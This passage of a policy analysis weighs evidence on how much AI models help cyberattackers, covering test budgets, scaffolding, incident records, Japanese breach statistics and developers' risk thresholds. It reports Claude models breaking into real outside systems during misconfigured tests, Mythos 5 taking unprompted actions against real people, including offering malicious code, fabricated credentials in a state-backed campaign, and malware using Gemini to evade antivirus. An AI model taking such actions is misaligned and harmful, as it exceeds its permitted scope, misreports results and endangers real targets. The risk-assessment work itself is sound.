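A test measures what a model did with a particular computing budget. When AISI ran seven models on its two earlier ranges, each tenfold increase in budget added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off. If an agent completes 10 steps for $10 and 14 for $100, it would complete 18 for $1,000 if the pattern holds. A developer who stops at $100 would report 14, but a ransomware gang that expects to earn millions could easily pay for more. AISI has also found that raising the budget limit changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

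A model's performance also depends on the software around it, called scaffolding, as it did for the agents that Tang and colleagues tested. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) ranked 18 models partly by how far each could get through a simulated company network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, only Claude Mythos could break in from outside and take control without a stolen password. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, but when Booz Allen combined it with software for running attacks, the result undercut the ranking. A developer can't know before release what scaffolding other people will build, so a low score is much weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

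Test scores can underestimate a model's ability if researchers leave its safeguards on. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) used 40 public challenges to help decide whether the model had crossed Amazon's risk threshold. The model knew more about security than its predecessor but solved no more challenges, which the researchers counted as evidence that it was safe to release. In at least one challenge, the model described the right approach, but Amazon's content filters blocked it from writing the final step. The score also counted only challenges that the model solved in a single response. It may have been a fair measure of the product Amazon was about to sell, but it underestimated what the model could do for someone who got around the filters and kept trying.

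These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. The tests probably overstate the risk to a well-defended company with a good security team, because an agent that has never faced a defender may set off an alarm long before it finishes. They are more informative about neglected systems, where an attacker can spend as much as the target is worth and move on if the attack fails. Without waiting for a test with defenders, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

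### Attacks that left the test

Some models have attacked real systems during tests, which is limited evidence that their abilities carry over beyond practice targets. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Nobody had prepared these systems for a test, so planted weaknesses can't explain the break-ins.

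AISI had a separate incident while testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this time with internet access it had deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* puts the total for both models at 19 actions. AISI found no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that in one case a model offered malicious code to a real software developer, who refused it.

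The 9 of 43 is therefore a rate of misbehaviour, not of successful attacks. Anthropic's four break-ins are better evidence of ability, but they don't give a success rate either, because nobody chose the targets at random or set out to count the failures. The break-ins show that models can get into some real systems, though those systems may have been unusually weak.

### Ability without adoption

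Tests can settle questions about AI's abilities that surveys can only collect opinions on. In summer 2025, many of the hackers HackerOne surveyed thought AI was weak at multi-step exploits. Less than a year later, a model completed an entire simulated attack on a company in a test. Researchers can also test a model before its release, whereas hackers can only describe tools they have already used.

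But capture-the-flag tests don't show how many people will use a model to attack. Suppose 100 criminals each make one attempt with an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. A better model that succeeds 99% of the time would raise the number of successful attacks from 90 to 99. If another 100 criminals started using the original agent instead, the number would rise to 180. As success rates approach 100%, the number of people who run these agents matters more than any further improvement in the model.

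Researchers could estimate r for survey respondents by asking whether they have installed an agent, whether they got it to work and what they use it for. HackerOne has already asked about agents, but it surveyed only legal hackers, most of whom are far more skilled than a novice. Intent is harder to measure, since few people will tell a researcher that they plan to commit a crime. Neither a survey nor a test can show how often criminals have already used an agent in a real attack.

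## What recorded attacks show

Records of attacks from autumn 2026 leave little doubt that criminals are using AI against real victims. Reported break-ins in Japan rose steeply in the same months, but it is much harder to tell whether AI caused that rise, because no record shows how many break-ins there would have been without AI.

### Who observes what

| Who keeps the record | What they can observe | What they usually miss |
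|---|---|---|
| AI developers | What attackers typed and what the model answered | Whether the attack worked, and any use of other companies' models |
| Security companies | Suspicious files and activity on customers' computers | Attacks on everyone else, and how the attacker wrote the files |
| Regulators | Breaches that companies have to report | Failed attacks, undetected attacks and the attacker's tools |
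| Government agencies | Incidents that victims bring to them, and secret intelligence | Victims who don't ask for help |
| Victims | The damage, and whatever the attacker left behind | What the attacker did before the break-in |

An AI developer can read a criminal's prompts, and the victim's regulator knows that data was stolen, but neither has the other's information. Combining their records would show far more than either set does alone, though developers and regulators rarely have a way to match them.

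### The attacker's side

Google and Anthropic both published major misuse reports in November 2025. Google's described malware that contacts an AI model while running. One such program, PROMPTFLUX, had Google's Gemini rewrite its code every hour to avoid antivirus software (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to ICAEW's *November cyber roundup foreign and AI threats grow*, a bulletin for accountants, Google concluded that these tools weren't very successful and were still being tested.

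Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. But Claude also made up usernames and passwords, and presented public information as secrets it had extracted.

The 80% to 90% figure doesn't measure uplift. If the group's own staff could have broken into the same organisations, AI added no successful break-ins there, although it may have freed the staff to attack others. Both reports are also a year old, and each developer sees only the misuse of its own models. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that cheap Chinese models are now popular for attacks, so if misuse of Claude or Gemini fell, criminals might have moved to those models.

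Mousicos describes a November 2026 study by the security company Check Point that didn't depend on any developer's records. Check Point examined criminals' installations of ARTEX, a tool that runs AI agents, and found the goals attackers had set, the models they had chosen and each step the agents took. In one campaign, the agents produced more than 400,000 messages across 292 targets, and the attacker gave no instructions after setup.

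Like the exposed prompt histories, these installations are better evidence of adoption than forum posts are, but they show uplift less clearly. At a minute per message, a person would need more than three working years to do the same work, but nobody would have done all of it by hand. Calculating the uplift would require knowing how many of the 292 targets the agents broke into, and how many the same attacker would have broken into without them. Check Point also found that the agents often made mistakes.

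### More attacks with AI, or more attacks

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers were using software that security testers had developed to run AI agents. ARTEX was the most prominent example, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

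The NCSC found that the attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It still called the result "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because an agent can try every known method on every system a company has connected to the internet, which a human would find slow and tedious. The agent is therefore more likely than a human to find a password that somebody forgot to change. A test for new techniques alone would not detect this kind of uplift.

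AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in total attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and the share using AI grows from 5% to 40%, AI-assisted attacks rise from 50 to 400 while the total stays the same. In September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in cyberattacks, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In early November, experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The NCSC may have had newer information when it published its post three weeks later, or attackers may have been switching to AI tools.

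Official counts also depend on how an agency classifies attacks. Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that the number of nationally significant attacks in Britain doubled in a year when the NCSC received the same number of calls for support as the year before. The attacks may have become more serious, or the NCSC may have classified more of them as significant. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but this is a forecast and should be kept separate from records of attacks.

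### Twelve files out of 405

Security companies can check whether a particular malicious file has appeared on their customers' computers. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team checked 405 malware samples with some link to AI and found that only 12 (3%) had appeared. Most of the others were researchers' demonstrations, files for testing defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name attached.

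The 3% is a share of files, 12 of 405. It doesn't measure the share of attacks that use AI or the success rate of AI malware, because many of the people who wrote the files never meant to attack anyone, and a single file can reach many victims. One of the 12, disguised as a recipe app, turned up at more than 50 organisations. Eight others were versions of the same ransomware, FunkSec, based on the list of files (the text gives seven).

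Some of the samples Unit 42 collected have only a weak link to AI. It included any sample that used AI in its code, delivery or branding, even cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. But the collection leaves out malware made with AI help that left no trace, as when a criminal asks a chatbot to correct 20 lines of an ordinary program.

The study's data from customers' computers are also older than its title suggests. They end in June 2025, 14 months before publication, so they can't show how criminals used the agents of 2026. Any sample in the collection created after that month could not appear in them.

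Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but doesn't help it evade detection. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found that signature-based antivirus software detected none of the malicious features in 39% of the AI-assisted samples it analysed, as of when it collected them. Such software looks for features of known malware, so it often misses new malware, whether or not AI helped write it. To tell whether AI helped these samples evade detection, we would need the same percentage for new malware written without AI. Palo Alto Networks' products also watch how a program behaves, and they raised an alert for all 12 samples, so both results can be right.

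### Mistakes that give AI away

Proofpoint, which sells email security, has collected examples of AI making attacks worse. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Proofpoint researcher Selena Larson called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Larson described malware that doesn't work, or that does something completely different from what its code comments describe. The group TA4903, which impersonates American government bodies, used to send sophisticated phishing emails. Since it began using AI, the text of its emails often hasn't matched the subject lines or attachments, and some emails have been blank.

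Larson's examples are real, but analysts also recognise AI by mistakes like these. A careful attacker removes the strange comments and tests the program, which may leave no sign of AI. Suppose 30 of 100 AI-assisted attacks are sloppy and 70 are competent. If analysts recognise AI in 80% of the sloppy attacks but only 10% of the competent ones, they will identify 24 sloppy and 7 competent attacks. They would then report that 77% of AI-assisted attacks are sloppy, when the true figure is 30%.

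The same problem affects research that finds AI helpful. The security company ReliaQuest concluded that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster without fundamentally changing attackers' methods (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*). ReliaQuest relied partly on "clues" that attackers had used AI to write phishing pages and malicious code, so it could have missed attackers who used AI without leaving clues.

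Worse emails can fool more people if a group sends enough of them. A group that sends 1,000 good emails and fools 2% of the recipients gets 20 victims. If AI lets it send 10,000 worse emails that fool 0.5%, it gets 50. Larson acknowledges that AI has increased the speed and scale of campaigns, so TA4903 could be doing more harm even though its emails have gotten worse.

### How a ransomware victim could know

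Four months before Larson's talk, Proofpoint published a survey of cybersecurity professionals with a very different message. Palmer (2026) reports in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* that 65% of organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack said AI had made it more effective. Proofpoint described evidence of AI involvement as "the norm, not the exception".

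To answer accurately, a victim would have to know that the attacker used AI and that the attack would have been less successful without it. Investigators can sometimes establish that the attacker used AI, for instance when the attacker leaves a history of prompts on a computer. More often, the victim has only a convincing email. In the survey, 40% said the attack got past their defences because the first message looked legitimate.

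People could write convincing emails long before AI could. If victims attributed every fluent email to AI, and 65% of the emails were fluent, then 65% of the victims surveyed would blame AI even if no attacker had used it.

The second part is a counterfactual question, and victims are in a worse position to answer it than hackers, who at least remember working without AI. A victim has to guess whether an employee would still have clicked if the attacker had written the email without AI.

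A survey of victims also leaves out the attacks that failed. If attackers used AI in 65% of successful attacks and 65% of failed ones, AI would have made no difference to the chance of success. To show that AI made attacks more effective, Proofpoint would need the figure for failed attacks and would have to compare similar attackers and targets.

Victims have a reason to blame AI, since that is less embarrassing than admitting their own defenses were badly set up. Even so, a quarter named misconfiguration or gaps in their security controls. Proofpoint also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against such emails. The survey is useful evidence that victims think AI is involved, but it adds very little to what is known about how much AI helps attackers.

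### 830 reports in 16 days

Companies in Japan must report certain data breaches within three to five days of discovering them. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent data leaks, counts the reports that involve unauthorised access.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | More than a million people affected | Number of people unknown |
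|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 | 7 | 31 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

Reports arrived about nine times as fast in October as in spring. The commission's summary doesn't mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says only that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of people using AI. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it possible that attackers used AI to research targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). Several other explanations need to be ruled out before anyone can attribute the increase to AI.

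A single attack can lead to many reports. If someone hacks a contractor that stores a company's customer data, both the contractor and the company may report it. On 13 November, an attack on one service, KARTE, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The October count contains about 670 more reports than September's daily rate would have produced. If less than a third of the companies affected by the KARTE attack each filed a report, that attack alone would produce as many.

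The KARTE attack came too late for the October count, but similar attacks had already begun to increase. A private research institute found fewer than 10 breaches a month at such service providers until the summer. The number surged from October and reached 52 in November. The institute counted 237 breaches of all kinds in November, far fewer than the commission's 830 for half of October. Duplicate reports could explain much of this difference, although the institute may also have missed many breaches. Every affected company lost data, but duplicates mean that the number of reports can rise much faster than the number of attacks.

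Publicity may have increased reporting too. The Personal Information Protection Commission issued an alert about large leaks on 7 October, midway through the counting period. By 12 October, Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space", according to *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies that read the news may have searched their systems and reported breaches they would otherwise have missed.

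The share of reports in which the number of people affected was unknown rose from 6% in spring to 24% in October. Companies may have rushed to report mere suspicions, or they may not have had time to investigate. Even without these reports, the October rate would be more than seven times the spring rate.

Reports of large breaches came in about 18 times as fast in October as in spring. Publicity is a harder explanation to support here, because a company that loses the data of a million people is less likely to keep quiet about it even in a normal month. This rise is the best sign in the data that serious attacks increased. It isn't conclusive, because a contractor and its clients can each report the same attack, so 22 reports might come from only a few attacks.

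The dates could also be misleading, because the commission records when it receives a report, not when the attacker broke in. If the alert prompted companies to look for old intrusions, break-ins from several months would all appear in October. An analyst comparing the count with a new AI model's release date might then credit the model with attacks that happened before it existed.

Attackers may also have switched from targets in other countries to targets in Japan. The ransomware group Qilin has called Japan one of the countries with the weakest computer security in the world, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*. 梅林 (2026) reported in *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認* that the government had found several cases of inadequate basic security. But security was presumably just as weak in spring, so weak security alone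 can't explain why the reports surged in October.

AI could itself have caused such a move. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that the Japanese language used to protect companies from foreign hackers and no longer does. If so, AI has helped foreign criminals attack Japanese companies. The worldwide number of attacks might still be the same if those criminals would otherwise have attacked companies in English-speaking countries.

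These explanations could all be true at once. But Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) points out that the true number of incidents could be even larger, because the count leaves out banks and telecommunications companies, which report elsewhere. Together with the NCSC's warning, the Japanese figures make it plausible that AI contributed to a real increase in attacks, but they don't show how much it contributed.

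### When defenders use AI too

Defenders' own use of AI can change the record even if attackers do nothing new. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes better detection of threats as one of AI's benefits. The number of recorded break-ins depends on detection:

recorded break-ins = actual break-ins × share that someone detects

If there are 1,000 break-ins a month and companies detect 40% of them, they record 400. If AI raises the detection rate to 60%, they record 600, a 50% increase, even though the number of break-ins hasn't changed.

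AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that one autonomous system examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, nearly all of them previously unreported. Patching these flaws helps prevent attacks, but attackers can use the patch announcements to locate the flaws. In August 2026, according to Larson, attackers gave language models the notes that accompanied browser patches and had them write exploits for the flaws. The exploits often misbehaved and were easy for defenders to notice, but they may have worked on some unpatched computers.

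Better defences can offset the help attackers get from AI, so a flat count of incidents doesn't prove that the help is small. If AI doubles the number of attempts and better defences halve each attempt's chance of success, the number of successful attacks stays the same, but without AI it would have halved.

### Comparisons that would isolate AI's effect

Comparing attacks that AI should affect with something it shouldn't can help separate AI's effect from other causes. If both rise, the shared part of the increase probably has another cause, such as more reporting. Statisticians call this approach difference-in-differences, and Japan's figures for spring 2026 allow a rough version that uses ratios instead of differences.

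Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 6,101 breach notifications of all kinds from April to June 2026, 25.7% above the average of the previous four quarters, according to MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026). *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* reports 19,417 for those four quarters, 1,256 of which involved unauthorised access.

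| Type of report | Quarterly average, fiscal 2025 | April to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 314 | 514 | 1.64 |
| All other breaches | 4,540 | 5,587 | 1.23 |

Reports of unauthorised access rose by 64%, while reports of other breaches, most of which probably had little to do with AI hacking, rose by 23%. If companies had become 23% more likely to report any breach, that would leave an increase in unauthorised access of about 33% (1.64 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.33). This remainder includes the effect of anything else that changed hacking in particular, so it doesn't isolate AI's effect. The other breaches may also include hacks of banks that the unauthorised access figures leave out. Repeating the calculation for October would require the number of other breaches reported in the same 16 days.

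Researchers could use the same method around the release of a new model. They would choose in advance one type of attack that the model does well, such as breaking into websites, and another that it hardly affects, then compare how both changed. They would need the dates of the break-ins, not of the reports. Data from several countries would be better than data from one, because a gang that moves from Germany to Japan would then not change the total. The main difficulty is that developers release models so often that their effects overlap. Attackers also take time to adopt a new model, so its effect might appear gradually over months.

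Another option is to follow the same group with and without access to AI. A developer that bans a criminal group's accounts knows the exact date, so a security company that tracks the group could count its attacks in the weeks before and after. If the group made 40 attacks in the month before the ban and 25 in the month after, AI might account for the difference. But developers are most likely to notice groups during unusually busy periods, and activity would often fall afterward even without a ban. Comparing banned groups with equally busy groups that kept their accounts would correct for this.

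A banned group may also switch to another model within days. The comparison would then show how much more the developer's model helps than other models criminals can get, instead of how much AI helps compared with working without it.

Decoy servers could supply the missing denominators, because they record failed attacks as well as successful ones. Researchers connect these computers, which have known weaknesses, to the internet and watch people attack them. Their counts don't depend on whether a company notices a breach or reports it. Researchers could compare the success rates of attackers who seem to be using AI agents and those who seem to be working by hand. They would have to guess who is using an agent, perhaps from the speed and pattern of the commands, and skilled attackers might recognise a decoy and leave. But researchers could still measure changes in the number of attempts by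 running the same decoys for years.

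## Which signals should count towards a risk threshold

Before releasing a new model, a developer has to judge whether it has crossed a risk threshold. No outside hacker has used the model by then, so surveys and incident records can only describe older models. How much this evidence should count also depends on what the threshold refers to, and the leading developers word their thresholds quite differently.

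### What the thresholds refer to

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", relative to a baseline without generative AI. The threshold is about uplift to people, so a trial like RAND's, in which half the participants have no AI, makes the right comparison.

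Once a model has crossed the threshold, Google DeepMind also takes into account what other public models can do when deciding whether to release it. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the added risk probably low. In the invented trial with 100 novices per group, the new model added 18 points over web search but would have added only 3 over an older, free model. Google DeepMind could therefore place the model over the threshold because of the 18-point gain and still justify releasing it because of the 3-point gain.

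OpenAI bases its thresholds partly on how much a model helps people and partly on what it can do alone. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet Californian and European rules, has three tiers for cyber offence. A tier 1 model offers about as much help as public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack. A tier 2 model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

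Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. These rules may change, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the policy.

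The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. An industry comparison from January 2026 attributes a cyber threshold to Anthropic, but that threshold comes from an older version of the policy. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, required by Californian law, that sorts its models' capabilities into tiers. Even without a cyber threshold in its main policy, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks in November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

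Companies can also sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks. One is cyber offence, which includes lowering barriers for attackers and automating tasks such as finding flaws. But each company defines its own risk tiers, so two signatories could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions about their danger.

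| Text | Uplift to people | Model acting alone | Role for surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Cyber uplift level 1 | No separate threshold | None named |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Tier 2, for small organisations | Tier 3, and the automation in tier 2 | None named |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | None named |
| EU code of practice | Lower barriers for attackers | Automated attacks and discovery of flaws | One of several sources of background information |

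### What the companies accept as evidence

All three companies rely mainly on tests of the model itself. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below the real threshold, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches it. It also considers expert assessments, outside evaluations and what it learns from monitoring released models. OpenAI starts with automated tests and adds attacks by human experts, consultations and third-party tests. It treats the abilities found in any single attempt as a lower bound on what others will get from the model.

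OpenAI also sets different standards for raising an alarm and for dismissing one. A test can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule that out. It did so in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal tests and expert assessments of its coming model Astra meant it could not rule out Critical capability.

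Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports that include test results and any other evidence it considered, but says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Ruling out a cyber threshold could easily become just as subjective once models pass most of the tests. Google DeepMind's approach has a similar weakness. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the approach relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

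Surveys have only a minor place in these documents. The EU code lists them with interviews, expert panels and incident databases as ways to gather information without testing the model. It lists studies of human uplift separately, as a form of model evaluation. OpenAI's list of its own background sources includes literature reviews and market analyses but not surveys. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers, suggests surveys only as one way to identify worst-case scenarios. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes controlled trials among evaluation methods, but concludes that it's still unclear which combination of evidence is enough.

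It is also unclear how much uplift is too much. Companies refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to decide for themselves what these words mean. A company could therefore measure an 18-point gain in an excellent trial and still have no rule for deciding whether that gain crosses its threshold.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't measure what the threshold describes. Amazon's cyber threshold concerns material uplift that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Krishna and colleagues relied on automated tests of Nova Premier and on Amazon's own security staff, who tried to get the model to write undetectable malware and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software. Nobody compared moderately skilled people working with and without the model.

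### How far a result should move a decision-maker

A result is strong evidence for a claim if it would be much more likely when the claim is true than when it's false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model materially helps novices to attack. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Most hackers in a survey then say that AI helps them. The official would put the probability of that result at 95% if the model helps novices and 85% if it doesn't. The second figure is high because hackers who use AI only to write reports would also say yes. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 0.48, so the official's estimate rises from 30%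 to about 32%.

The next table applies the same calculation to other results. All the numbers are invented. For the trials, the chance of a significant result is the statistical power if the model helps, and 5% if it doesn't.

| Result | Chance if the model helps novices | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, most say AI helps | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 32% |
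| Trial with 40% power, not significant | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |
| Trial with 40% power, significant | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |
| Trial with 80% power, not significant | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 8% |
| Survey, most don't say AI helps | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 12.5% |

A trial with 40 people per group has about 40% power to detect a gain of 18 points. If it finds no significant gain, the official should still think there is about a 20% chance that the model helps novices. If it does find one, the probability rises to 77%. A small trial can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a model helps novices than that it doesn't.

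In the last row, a disappointing survey would reduce the official's estimate further than the small trial's null result, because almost everyone expects hackers to say that AI helps and the opposite answer would be a surprise. This is weak support for surveys, since the result depends heavily on two small probabilities that nobody has measured. If the 5% were really 10%, the estimate would fall only to 22%. Researchers can calculate a trial's power from its design and the size of gain they want to detect, but the survey's probabilities are guesses about hackers' pride, their enthusiasm and who replies.

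More surveys wouldn't help much either, because they would share most of the same biases. Ten independent surveys, each with a ratio of 1.12, would raise the official's estimate from 30% to about 57%, but with those shared biases the estimate should stay close to 32%.

The calculation also shows a problem with a common rule for trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's method for measuring how much models help non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The method counts uplift as material only if it's both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Under that rule, a model that really does help has a 60% chance of passing a trial with 40% power. The developer usually decides how many people to recruit, so under this rule the easiest way to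 get a dangerous model approved is to run a small, cheap trial.

The rest of the method would work well for cyberattacks. Gupta and colleagues define in advance who counts as a non-expert, what the comparison is and what result would cross the threshold. They also keep early warning signs separate from confirmed findings. The distinction matters because, by one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four fields tested, but the human study confirmed material uplift only for radiological attacks.

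### What probability is high enough

No probability is high enough by itself to justify a delay, because that depends on what a delay costs and what a mistake would cost. A precaution is worth taking if:

probability that the model helps × harm the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Suppose delaying a model costs $100 million, including the cost to defenders who have to wait for it, and prevents $1 billion in harm if the model materially helps novices but none if it doesn't. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability that the model materially helps novices is above 10%.

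The official's starting estimate of 30% is above that, and so are 32%, 21%, 12.5% and 77%. Of the five results in the table, only the null result from the larger trial would justify releasing the model without delay. In this example, further evidence is therefore mainly useful for showing that a precaution is unnecessary, and only a well-powered trial is good enough to show that. The 30% is invented, and it is probably too low for the best models of late 2026, since Sperisen and colleagues found that public agents could solve all of RAND's challenges.

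Cheaper precautions need less evidence. Extra monitoring that costs $5 million and would prevent half the harm is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. But the delay would be worthwhile only above 20% if it prevented only half the harm, because criminals could soon get a similar model elsewhere. The official's probability of 21% after the small trial would then barely justify the delay.

### A role for each kind of evidence

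None of the developers' frameworks assigns a fixed role to each kind of evidence. The roles proposed below are based on what each method can be used to observe.

| Evidence | Proposed role | Enough to tighten safeguards? | Enough to relax them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | Trigger precautions before release | Yes | No |
| Randomised trials | Estimate who gains, and by how much | Yes | Yes, if they rule out a gain above a limit set in advance |
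| Incident records | Check whether the harm is happening | Yes | No |
| Surveys of hackers | Track adoption and choose what to test next | No, but they can prompt a review | No |

Agent tests come first because a developer can run them in days on an unreleased model. The tests should focus on the bottleneck steps of an attack, as Aguirre and colleagues recommend for all measurement of uplift. The Frontier Model Forum suggests checking five tasks: planning an attack, discovering an unknown flaw, writing complex malware, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a well-protected target without human help. For each task, the developer should ask whether the model does significantly better than other available resources.

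The developer could write down a rule before testing. For example, it could restrict access to a model if an agent completes a bottleneck step in at least one of ten attempts and novices working alone almost never complete it. A low score shouldn't count as a reason to leave access unrestricted, because another team may get better results from the same model.

Trials can then show whether the precaution is necessary and whether it is aimed at the right people. Refusing crude requests may be enough if novices gain the most. Experienced attackers know how to disguise a request as legitimate work, so if they gain the most, refusals will do less and checking who gets access matters more. The Frontier Model Forum notes that current policies mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally have no thresholds for expert, well-funded groups, which could do the greatest harm.

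A trial should justify relaxing safeguards only if its whole confidence interval is below the limit, such as a gain of 10 percentage points. That approval should expire when someone connects the model to much better tools, because the trial didn't test those.

Governments should agree on such rules early, because anyone who sets a limit after seeing the results can easily choose one that the model passes. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, advise policymakers to establish a framework for decisions even though the precise abilities of AI attackers are unknown.

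### When a survey should prompt a review

A survey can reveal an AI capability that nobody has thought to test. Suppose a bug bounty platform asks a random sample of its hackers whether, on their latest target, an agent completed a step they couldn't have done themselves. In March, 10% of 1,000 hackers say yes, and in September, 30% of the same 1,000 do. Sampling error alone would explain a change of only 3 or 4 points. If most of those who say yes name the same step, such as turning a known flaw into a working exploit, the developer should test that step within weeks.

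This survey is good enough to act on because it asks about a recent event, the same hackers answer both times, and their answers point to a particular step, so testers know what to do. The developer and the platform should agree beforehand on how big a rise would start a review, perhaps 10 points, so that neither can dismiss an inconvenient result.

A single figure from one point in time, such as 82% of hackers using AI, meets none of these conditions. It could still help estimate how quickly people adopt new tools, which affects how long a developer has to respond after release.

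The review should require only a few agent tests and a look at misuse records. Delaying a release because of a survey would let a few thousand enthusiastic hackers, or a company that profits from their enthusiasm, decide what everyone else can use.

A survey alone should never be grounds for concluding that a model is below the risk threshold. Before a model's release, the respondents haven't used it, and after release, surveys miss most criminals and would-be attackers. Even respondents who have used a model may badly underestimate it, as the contestants studied by Tang and colleagues did.

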